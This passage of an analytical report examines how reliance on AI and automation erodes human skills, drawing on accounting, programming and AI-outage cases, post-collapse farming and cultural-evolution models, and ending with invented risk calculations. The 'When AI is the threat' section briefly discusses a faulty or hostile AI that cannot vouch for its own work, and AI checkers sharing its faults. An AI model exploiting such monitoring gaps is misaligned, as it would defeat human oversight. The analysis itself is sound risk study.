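In this small study, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 13 of the company's accountants and a manager, but only three of them had used both systems. They were unhappy about losing the program, which may have biased their memories, and nobody had tested their skills before or during its use. Lenharo writes that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but that seems to be true of only one of them. Another had never managed fixed assets without the program, so she had no manual skill to lose. The evidence that a decade of automation made people forget therefore comes largely from one person, although the missing allocations show that the company as a whole had lost the knowledge.

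The case counts against the idea that prevention stays largely intact. The accountants were supposed to prevent errors in the company's books, but after the company lost the program, a serious error continued for a year or more. The damage was limited because the company had time to find and correct the error. People responding to an emergency would not have a year to notice a missed step. Survivors of a catastrophe might, but they probably couldn't call a supplier or copy an old program.

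### Programmers in Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on April 28. Programmers had little warning, and ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries. Researchers could therefore compare the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

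*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference over the next three business days.

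The 50% figure rests on very few events. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italian users listed an organisation, and on a typical day only about 2.4% of them published a release, so halving that rate means roughly two dozen fewer releases over the two days. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths. Broader measures of output did not fall significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

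The same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and compares four working days before the block with four after it. Overall output did not fall significantly, and the share of users active on a given day probably did not fall by more than about 4%. But the chance that a user closed an issue (a bug report or other task on a project's to-do list) on a given day fell by about a third, from a base of 1.4%.

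Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users wrong answers that they could not spot, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted them. They measured experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is a crude guide to skill.

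Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion by looking at a longer period. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block, or a little more than one day's output in a month of 20 working days. It fell most among less experienced users, contrary to what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

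The two results on total output can both be true, because a programmer can be active on as many days as before but get less done, and some delays take weeks to show up. The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. Beginners may have benefited from a few days without misleading answers and then suffered from weeks without help, but neither study tests this.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that users took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, which they interpret as slower learning. But the measure counts languages that people used for the first time, whether or not they learned them. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a program in an unfamiliar language may learn very little, as Shen and Tamkin's trial with the Trio library suggests.

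The Italian studies mainly measure how much people slow down when they lose a fairly new assistant. They are not good evidence of deskilling, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it, which is too short for experienced programmers to have lost much of their ability.

They may not measure even that very well, because many people found a way around the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous network, rose by roughly 9% over the week. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the brief fall in releases to programmers spending time looking for such workarounds. Others could switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the block did not affect. But many employers forbid VPNs on work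 computers, so some programmers probably had to work without ChatGPT at the office. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that workarounds and other AI tools made little difference to their results. If they are wrong, a complete loss of AI would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

### The withdrawal of Claude's strongest models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Some US organisations regained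 Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and by the next day Fable 5 was widely available again.

The withdrawal is weak evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Nobody could have lost a skill to it in that time, though the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was long enough for many people to learn to love the model and miss it. The order also covered only those two models, so most users could go back to the older Claude model or competitor's model they had used the week before. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) gives no figures on how many people switched or how much work they lost.

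The episode tells us more about how easily a government could remove several tools at once. While Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still restricted, OpenAI said it would, at the administration's request, limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the US government. Users lost nothing they already had, since the model was new. But a company planning to replace Anthropic's best model with OpenAI's would have found the same government restricting both. The Commerce Department also reserved the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic. Having two suppliers therefore protects a user less than it seems to if both are subject to the same government.

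### Developers during Claude outages

Short outages in 2026 affected people who had relied on AI more heavily than the Italian programmers could have. During an outage on February 24, the startup founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90% (NDTV, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*). He also said he had just realised that he had not typed a line of code in two months. Another user felt that they were forgetting how to code but learning to plan and design better, which resembles the skill reallocation that van de Sande and colleagues proposed for endoscopists.

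Claude broke down again in early March and had problems for about two days. Gauresh Pandit, a senior developer at Meta, switched to work that did not involve code. He said that he still had the skill but that writing code by hand would have taken longer, according to Highload's *«Вже не можу писати код вручну»*, a Ukrainian account of a Business Insider article. If he was right, the outage only inconvenienced him and took some of his time. But the accountants would probably also have said that they could manage before they had to, and Pandit didn't test his belief, because he put off the coding until Claude came back.

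Postponing work is sensible when a tool will be back soon. On September 29, for example, most Claude services recovered within about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Checks on unreleased code and routine cancer screening can wait that long, but an emergency response often can't.

Delays can be worse when AI agents work unattended. During an outage in August, a user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* warned that people who had left agents running overnight would find the work undone in the morning. Unlike a chatbot user, who notices at once that the chatbot has stopped, someone who has handed over a task completely may lose several hours before starting to look for another way to do it.

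These reports show that some developers felt dependent on AI, but not how common this was or how well they would have worked without it. People who can't work during an outage are more likely to complain online than those who carry on, and jokes spread more widely than careful accounts. A company could find out more by comparing the quality and speed of its developers' work during outages with the same developers' work before they adopted AI.

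### When no substitute is left

In each of these cases people had something to fall back on. The accountants had spreadsheets and the old program's records, the Italians had VPNs and other coding tools, and users of Fable 5 had older models. Most Claude users could wait a few hours or try another company's AI. A catastrophe that disabled data centres or the internet would remove most of these options at once.

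Substitutes may fail even if the original problem doesn't affect them directly. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blamed the March outage on a surge of new users. Highload links the surge to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and OpenAI's deal with it, after which people deleted ChatGPT in unusual numbers and downloads of Claude rose sharply. ChatGPT was still working at the time. If a leading AI service stopped altogether, far more people might switch to its competitors at once and overload them, even if the competitors ran on separate computers and shared no technical fault with it.

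The small drop in Italian output is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if all AI disappeared. Even so, losing only AI would be easier than losing it in a disaster, because a programmer would still have manuals, search engines and experienced colleagues, and would not usually be worried about food or their family's safety.

### How dependence might grow over the years

When Italian programmers lost access to ChatGPT after at most four months of use, they produced between 0% and about 6% less. When the Finnish accountants lost their accounting program after more than ten years, they could not do parts of their job, and their company overlooked a required step for at least a year. This suggests that people mainly slow down if they lose a tool soon after adopting it, but that losing it after about a decade can leave whole tasks undone.

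Staff turnover is one reason to expect growth over that timescale, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 10% of a team leaves each year, and the replacements learn the job only with the tool. After four months, about 3% of the team has never worked without it. That share rises to 10% after one year and 65% after ten. The team might still cope at that point if the remaining third could teach the others, but after 20 years only about one person in eight would have the old skill. Real turnover varies widely, and people who stay may forget some of what they know, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

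The estimate from the cases is very weak. It joins two points that differ in the tool, the occupation and the way researchers measured the effect, and the later point depends on three people's memories. Between four months and ten years there is little evidence except anecdotes from developers, so dependence could rise steadily, level off early or jump when the last experienced colleague retires. How much work people hand over also matters. Someone who hands over all their coding for two months may lose more practice than someone who asks for occasional help for two years. The accounting program did a narrow job reliably, whereas Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation more broadly. Dependence on generative AI could spread to more tasks and build up faster, although its mistakes may give people a reason to stay alert.

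## Feeding survivors and rebuilding after industry stops

The accountants and programmers lost one tool while almost everything around them kept working. Survivors of a global catastrophe would probably lose AI because they had lost electricity and communications, and those losses would also stop water pumps, fertiliser factories and eventually tractors. Resilience is therefore the layer in which people are most likely to need unaided skill. But they would also be short of seed, tools and much else, so lack of skill may not be their main problem.

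### Harvests without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if electricity grids failed worldwide and stayed down. A severe solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions or coordinated cyberattacks could cause this, as could a pandemic so deadly that people feared going to work and maintenance stopped. Manufacturers currently need 12 to 24 months to produce a large transformer, so repairs could take years.

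The estimate covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into small squares and fitted a statistical model that relates the yield in each square to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then changed the inputs to match conditions after the disaster.

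In the first year, farmers have enough diesel to run their machinery but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide. Irrigation that needs powered pumps stops. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep the cattle they need for work. From the second year there is no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide, so cattle pull the ploughs and their manure is the only source of added nitrogen.

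| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields would fall most where farming is most industrialised. In North America and Oceania, they would fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% afterwards, and parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%. The average loss in Africa would be about 26%, with little difference between the first year and later years. The African figure is less certain because data there are sparse and the model performs poorly where yields are already low.

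People could eat the large amounts of corn and soybeans that farmers now feed to animals, so losing almost half the harvest would not necessarily mean losing half the food. In other ways the estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that some transport still works and that food still reaches people, and it leaves out many problems, such as a shortage of suitable seed. An earlier estimate, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, put the loss at 60%.

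### Farming by hand

The model also leaves out what farmers know. It estimates the effect of losing machinery by comparing mechanised farmland with land now farmed by hand or with animals, often by people who have farmed this way all their lives. When the model removes the tractors from an American grain farm, it in effect assumes that the farmers have the same experience. The actual owners would probably do worse, at least for the first few harvests. Moersdorf and colleagues list farmers' ability to change their methods among the three most important omissions, along with seed supply and crop varieties.

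Moersdorf and colleagues allow one working animal for every 5 hectares. Draught cattle typically cover 7.4 hectares each, but farmers no longer breed cattle for work, so modern animals would probably manage considerably less. At one animal per 5 hectares, a 500-hectare farm that grows only grain, and may have no cattle at all, would need 100 animals, along with feed, harnesses and people able to train and drive them.

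Farming without machinery would also need many more workers. Before farmers had machinery, feeding everyone took the labour of most of the population. If that became true again, most farm workers would be former drivers, nurses or programmers, and only a small minority would be existing farmers learning an older method.

Skill can only partly solve the problem of seed. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that companies design to perform well for a single year, and seed saved from that crop may do badly. An experienced grower could save seed from the best plants, but would still be working with varieties bred for heavy fertiliser use. There may not be enough traditional seed for all the land now farmed.

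The first year after industry stops is the best time to learn to farm without it, because people can still harvest with tractors while they build carts and tools and work out which crops to rotate. But global food reserves usually last only four to seven months, so people would have to grow food while they were still learning.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, a 2025 report, considers almost the opposite disaster, in which all agriculture stops at once but infrastructure is undamaged. The scenario is deliberately extreme, and Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that a war that destroyed crops would damage infrastructure too. With working factories, people can produce some food without fields. The report's examples include protein from natural gas and sugar from wood, and most such foods depend on industry, as it notes. Making them requires chemists and engineers, who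 would probably still have AI to help them. Lost skill would therefore do much less harm than in a world without electricity.

### What AI adds to an older loss

Most people in rich countries lost the ability to feed themselves long before AI, as machinery and specialisation let them do other work. A programmer who cannot plough with cattle today could not have done it in 2015 either. Nobody seems to have measured how much further AI has reduced practical skills, though for ploughing the reduction is probably close to zero.

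AI could do more harm among people who still have practical knowledge. A farmer who lets software decide when to sow and what to spray may gradually lose the ability to judge soil or recognise a plant disease. That ability would be especially valuable without pesticides. Vets and mechanics who came to rely on AI for diagnosis could lose their skills in the same way.

Losing even a small number of the people who can farm without modern inputs could matter, because they would have to teach everyone else. Moersdorf and colleagues expect the small farms that still use traditional methods to help retrain other farmers. If one person in 500 could farm without modern inputs, and each could train 20 others in a season who could then teach, about 4% of people would know how after one season and 88% after two. If AI had halved the number of people who could teach at the start, the figures would be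 2% and 44%, leaving more than half of people to be trained in a third season.

By this estimate, AI would have removed the skill from only one person in a thousand, which hardly anyone would notice in normal times. The loss would lengthen training by up to one season, a modest delay over a century of recovery but a disaster if food runs out in the meantime. Real trainees would need longer before they could teach well, so the number of experienced people at the start would matter even more.

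### Why extinction still looks unlikely

A shortage of farming skill could kill huge numbers of people without making extinction much more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a catastrophe causes extinction only if it kills everybody or prevents a long-term recovery (the second possibility overlaps with capability risks). The term e in their formula therefore depends more on whether anyone can cope than on how well the average person does.

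Many people would have a good chance of feeding themselves if industry stopped. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has written about the collapse of civilisation, estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. She expects that more than 50 million people would have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves even if half of humanity died and the survivors lost industrial food, water and power. Isolated hunter-gatherers do not depend on AI either.

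Other survivors would have some time to learn while they lived on what was left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez calls this the grace period and expects it to last between a year and a decade for those who survive the initial struggle over supplies. It would be shorter in the disaster that Moersdorf and colleagues describe, because nearly everyone would still be alive and need food when the grid failed.

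Rodriguez considers extinction within about a generation very unlikely even if a nuclear war killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate. She thinks it would still be fairly unlikely if 99.99% of people died, leaving about 800,000. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Part of Rodriguez's argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 3,000. If they were in eight groups of a million, with the same 99% chance for each, it would be 92%. These figures assume that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that they are too low if the fates are linked.

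Shared dependence on AI is one thing that could make many groups of survivors fail together. Groups of former office workers on different continents might all fail in the same winter because none of them could grow food, and having 800 such groups would then add little protection. Subsistence farmers make this kind of shared failure less likely because they don't depend on AI. AI could therefore raise e substantially if these farmers came to rely on it too, for example by taking all their planting advice from a phone and no longer teaching their children how to decide for themselves. Further loss of skill in cities would probably affect e much less, though it could greatly increase the number of deaths.

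Few people have studied any of this closely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, but she spent only five to ten hours analysing how people would survive the first years without food, water and power systems.

### Recovery and the use of books

Survivors might never rebuild an advanced civilisation. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill judges recovery likely. It could take centuries, according to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summarising one of the book's chapters. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the subject, said in a comment on the video that permanent collapse is unlikely.

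In a separate draft, Rodriguez put the chance of recovering today's level of technology at between 97% and 99.99%. She started with how long industrialisation might take if history ran again, then assumed that survivors would manage it 3 to 90 times faster because they would have books, memories and abandoned machines to learn from. This gave recovery times of 100 to 33,000 years. She then estimated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before they recovered, using a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year.

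The calculation assumes that people always recover if they survive long enough, so lost skill matters only because it delays recovery. Rodriguez's rough upper limit for this delay is 250,000 years, for people who have lost the knowledge they need to rebuild quickly. At the same rate of natural disasters, they would still have about a 75% chance of recovering. The real chance could be lower, because the calculation leaves out wars and the possibility that people settle permanently into a simpler way of life.

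Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for a very long time.

A good manual could help survivors by explaining how to rotate crops, add potassium to soil with wood ash, or supply phosphorus with crushed bones. Rodriguez estimates that survivors who mastered such methods and built good tools could reach the productivity of Britain's agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people. Survivors would also have to recover industrial knowledge, such as chemistry and metalworking, which would take longer.

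But a manual helps only people who can find it, understand it and practise before their food runs out. They also need to know what to look up. The Finnish accountants overlooked a required step for a year or more because nobody remembered that it existed, and a first-time farmer could likewise fail to save seed for the next year. Once everyone has grown up asking AI for instructions, fewer people may be used to working from a long text without being able to ask questions. How much this would slow them down is unknown.

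Books also tend to be general, while farming depends on local soil, weather and pests. Rodriguez cites several expeditions that ended badly because the explorers lacked local knowledge. The Franklin expedition had more than 100 fit, trained and well-supplied men, but they slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Other European explorers died in much gentler and more fertile parts of Australia and Florida. These men had learned the wrong skills for the place rather than lost their skills to machines, and most city dwellers would have the same problem after a collapse. The explorers might have lived if they had learned from the local people, and survivors near a community of subsistence farmers would have a similar chance to learn.

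### A model of skill loss in small populations

Even if the first survivors learn to farm, the next generation has to learn from them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that a small population can lose its harder skills in passing them on, even when everyone is trying to learn.

Henrich based the argument on Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but none from roughly the last 3,500 years. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians had also lost, or never developed, fitted winter clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

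In the model, each generation has N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person they know of. They typically fall short by an amount α, because watching an expert does not reveal everything the expert does. Their results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally someone does better than the expert through luck or experiment. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

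where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula has a fairly simple origin. In a population of N people, the best is expected to be β ln N above the average, because a larger group is likelier to include someone exceptional. Learners end up, on average, α − 0.577β below that best person. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided distribution that Henrich used for their results, in which a few learners do far better than most. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in average skill.

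Skill stays the same when these two effects cancel out, which happens when N equals

e^(α/β − 0.577)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the probability of extinction. The population needs about 1,670 learners to keep the skill if α/β is 8, and about 12,400 if α/β is 10. A skill that is slightly harder to copy can therefore require a much larger population.

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill. The island had about 4,000 people, but men and women did different work, and children and the old were unlikely to take up new methods. With β set to 1 and α to 8, average skill falls by 0.74 each generation among 800 learners but rises by 0.87 among 4,000. An easier skill, with α of 6, would still improve among 800 learners. This fits Henrich's reading of the archaeology, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while more complicated equipment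 disappeared. However, Henrich did not measure α or β for any real skill, so survivors could not use the model to calculate how many people they need to preserve blacksmithing.

The model conflicts somewhat with the comfort Rodriguez takes from separate groups. If a fifth of people are learners, as Henrich estimated for Tasmania, an isolated group of 1,000 has 200 learners and can keep only skills with α/β below about 5.9. A thousand such groups that regularly learned from one another could keep skills with α/β up to about 12.8. Isolation protects a group from its neighbours' disasters but makes difficult skills harder to keep. Occasional visits by travelling craftsmen might provide much of the benefit of contact without making the groups depend on one another for food.

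N includes only people who are trying to learn the skill, so AI could shrink it before any catastrophe. If only 500 people in a country of 50 million still learn to farm with animals, the pool of learners for that skill is smaller than Tasmania's was.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Read (2006) argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. On this account, people are more likely to drop a skill because they change how they get food or switch to another technology than because they run short of experts. Difficult skills take time to learn, and people may have better uses for that time.

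Henrich had already compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, where people lived in a colder climate on similar food, including seals, shellfish and birds. They had bows, seal nets, sewn clothes and several kinds of barbed spear. This makes it harder to believe that Tasmanians had no use for any of these things. The Fuegians also had more people and more contact with larger populations, which fits the model. But one comparison cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences between the two places.

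Read also objected that learners could not all have copied the best person on the island. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) replied that assuming they could makes skill loss less likely in the model. If people could learn only from the best person nearby, they would have fewer experts to choose from, and the effect of a small population would be stronger.

That reply does not cover every way of learning. In simulations by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), reported in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, population size has no consistent effect on skill when learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do. Henrich's original paper shows that the break-even population stays the same if most learners copy a parent, as long as some copy the best person. So the two sides disagree partly about whether enough people in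 small societies seek out experts. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which parents are the main teachers, but Henrich considers some of that evidence unreliable.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute what happened in Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If this account is right, they lost a simpler skill than others they kept, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

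Evidence from other societies is mostly unfavourable to Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for the complexity of tools or culture. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and neither accounted for specialisation, which lets a few people spend much more time on a difficult craft. A society with specialists may therefore have better blacksmiths than one in which everybody learns a little metalwork, even though fewer people learn the craft.

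The model is therefore a weak basis for predicting what survivors would lose, and its break-even populations should not be treated as safe minimums. Read's explanation seems closer to how AI might cause people to lose skills. Even farmers with thousands of neighbours to learn from could stop learning a skill because a machine does it for them.

This account is more encouraging for recovery than Henrich's. People who gave up a skill because they didn't need it would have a strong reason to relearn it once they needed it again. Vaesen and colleagues also note that extra practice can make up for having fewer gifted learners. Survivors would practise farming every day, but they would get much less practice at rare tasks, such as treating an unfamiliar crop disease, and might have no expert left to ask.

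Relearning can still be slow. Henrich describes the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people had lost the ability to build canoes and gone without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had begun to build them again, but the new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the local islands.

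## Comparing the cases with a simple calculation

The cases so far range from a missed growth in one patient to a world without industry. We can still compare them by asking which layer people needed, whether the machine was available, and whether people could manage without the machine. In the table, the layers refer to the specific harm in each case, so stopping a cancer or an accounting error counts as prevention.

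| Case | Layer needed | Was the machine available? | Skill that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer screening | Prevention | No, on planned days | Spotting growths unaided | Detection fell in Poland, but studies in Norway and Japan found no lasting loss |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Prevention | Running but wrong | Knowing how the system fails and reading other evidence | Petrov reported a false alarm |
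| AI-written code and research | Prevention | Running, but unable to vouch for its own work | Finding errors and judging research | Engineers who learned a new library with AI did worse on a test of it |
| Finnish accountants, 2015 | Prevention | No, the company had dropped it | Knowing which steps the job required | Nobody noticed a missing step for a year or more |
| Collapse of the Iberian grid, 2025 | Prevention | Running, but prepared for a different problem | Planning beforehand, almost nothing in the last 90 seconds | Spain and Portugal lost power |
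| Restart of the Iberian grid | Response | Partly | Black starts and coordination | Transmission was back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Ukrainian blackout, 2015 | Response | No, attackers had disabled it | Closing breakers by hand | Power returned within six hours |
| Italian programmers, 2023 | None (ordinary work) | Blocked, with ways around the block | Programming | Output fell by between 0% and about 6% |
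| Farming after industry stops | Resilience | Almost certainly not | Growing food by hand and teaching others | Hypothetical: harvests fall by a third to a half, but extinction looks unlikely |

The cases suggest that skill matters when the machine is missing or wrong and people have time to act. The layer matters mainly because it affects how likely those conditions are. The table leaves out the ordinary days when automation worked and nobody needed the skill, which may be why prevention looks surprisingly exposed. We therefore need to know both how often the machine is unavailable and what happens when it is.

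### How a layer's chance of failure depends on skill

A layer can fail in two ways. Either the AI is available and the layer fails anyway, or the AI is unavailable and people fail without it. If u is the chance of unavailability, m the failure rate with AI and h the failure rate for people alone, the layer fails with probability

q = (1 − u)m + u·h

This q replaces c, g or e in the formula for extinction risk, depending on the layer. The formula for q is only an illustration devised for this comparison, and all the numbers in the examples are invented. They show how the parts fit together and are not estimates of any real risk. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a similar structure to model a firm whose output comes from AI when the AI works and from an unaided worker when it fails.

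Deskilling raises h. If h rises by 0.2, q rises by 0.2 × u, which is 0.01 when u is 0.05 and 0.18 when u is 0.9. The harm from deskilling is therefore proportional to u.

However, the three layers' failure probabilities multiply, so the relative rise in q matters more than the absolute rise, and the relative rise also depends on m. When h doubles, q grows by a percentage equal to the share of the layer's failures that happen without AI. With u at 0.05, m at 0.1 and h at 0.2, both figures are about 10%. If better AI cut m to 0.01, both would be about 50%. Prevention would be much safer, but a larger share of the remaining risk would depend on human skill.

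### When AI is not the threat

Consider an engineered pandemic unrelated to AI. AI is nearly always available for routine screening, less dependable during the emergency, and probably unavailable after a global catastrophe. Suppose deskilling doubles h in every layer.

| Layer | u | m | h with skill kept | h with skill lost | q with skill kept | q with skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
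| Response | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Resilience | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All three fail | | | | | 0.0052 | 0.0162 |

Lost skill makes extinction 3.1 times as likely. Prevention fails only about 10% more often, while response fails 46% more often and resilience 95% more often. The claim about lost skill predicts this pattern.

In a world that never adopted AI, people with full skill fail at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 across the three layers, which gives a total extinction risk of 0.0160. With AI and deskilling, the total is almost the same, at 0.0162, but prevention is stronger and resilience is weaker. The chance of a catastrophe starting falls from 0.2 to 0.115, and the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 0.08 to about 0.044. However, a global catastrophe that does happen is nearly twice as likely to end in extinction.

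Anyone who also cares about disasters short of extinction might welcome this exchange, since global catastrophes become just over half as likely. The loss would also be hard to notice, because people would see fewer catastrophes and nothing in ordinary life would show how badly they would cope with a global one.

With these failure rates, a layer with AI and deskilled people does better than one with skilled people alone as long as the AI is unavailable less than a third of the time (u < 1/3). u is well below that limit for prevention, just below it for response, and far above it for resilience.

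Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found a similar shift in a simulated organisation that uses an automated checker to catch errors. They varied the quality of the checker and calculated how much practice and training the organisation would pay for. While it worked, a better checker raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organisation kept no routine practice, and when the checker first failed after working for a long time, staff caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the weaker checker.

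Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the better checker still missed fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. The model assumes that its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of mistakes, and they still let skill decline because they gain from it on average. An average gain is a poor reason to let skill decline when one interruption could end in extinction, because there would be no later periods to make up for it.

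### When AI is the threat

Now suppose the danger is a faulty or hostile AI. People cannot trust it to check itself, and they may be unable to trust similar systems during the response. Let u be 0.8 for both prevention and response and 0.9 for resilience, with m and h as in the pandemic example. The values for prevention and response are below 1 because some other AI might still be trustworthy.

Deskilling now raises the chance that prevention fails from 0.18 to 0.34, and the chance that response fails from 0.36 to 0.68. The chance that resilience fails rises from 0.19 to 0.37, as before. The total rises from 0.0123 to 0.0855, or 6.9 times. Lost skill now weakens prevention too, so all three layers fail almost twice as often. Comparing this case with a world without AI isn't useful, because the threat would not exist there.

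The result depends heavily on whether other AIs can do the checking. If they reduced u to 0.2 for both prevention and response, lost skill would multiply the total by about 3.5 instead of 6.9. That would require checkers whose faults differ from those of the AI they check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds, defends and tests, gives some reason to doubt that they would differ enough. It cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program and found that the versions shared many failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Better checkers might therefore reduce m without reducing u by as much as their test scores suggest.

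### Skill and reliability affect each other

The calculation changes h while holding u and m fixed, but in practice deskilling can also raise m, because people catch some of the AI's mistakes while it is running. For prevention in the pandemic example, AI is available 19 times as often as it is unavailable, so adding one percentage point to m raises the failure rate as much as adding 19 points to h. If lost skill raised m from 0.10 to 0.12 as well as doubling h, prevention would fail 28% more often than with full skill, compared with 10% more often if only h doubled. How much lost skill raises m depends on how many mistakes people were catching before, which may have been few because of automation bias.

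Reliability affects skill in turn, because people practise less when the AI rarely fails. In their model, Singh and colleagues calculate how much involvement workers need to keep their skill from declining. On a scale from 0, where AI does everything it can, to 1, where workers take as large a part as possible, the required level is

f / (f + l·u)

where f is how fast idle workers forget and l is how fast active ones learn. With values from one of their examples (f = 0.3 and l = 0.5), it is 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. More reliable AI therefore makes skill both less useful on an average day and more expensive to keep. The formula rests on their assumption that people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, which may not hold for every job.

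*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that periodic AI failures strengthen human skill. In that model, people's skill collapses abruptly once the AI becomes capable enough, and recovery is extremely slow. Nobody has shown that real skills behave like this, but if they do, h could double with little warning.

Within one layer, greater reliability can still be worth the loss of practice. If engineers cut u for prevention from 0.05 to 0.01, prevention would fail with a probability of 0.109 even if people lost all their skill and failed every time. That is slightly lower than the 0.115 in the pandemic example after people lost skill.

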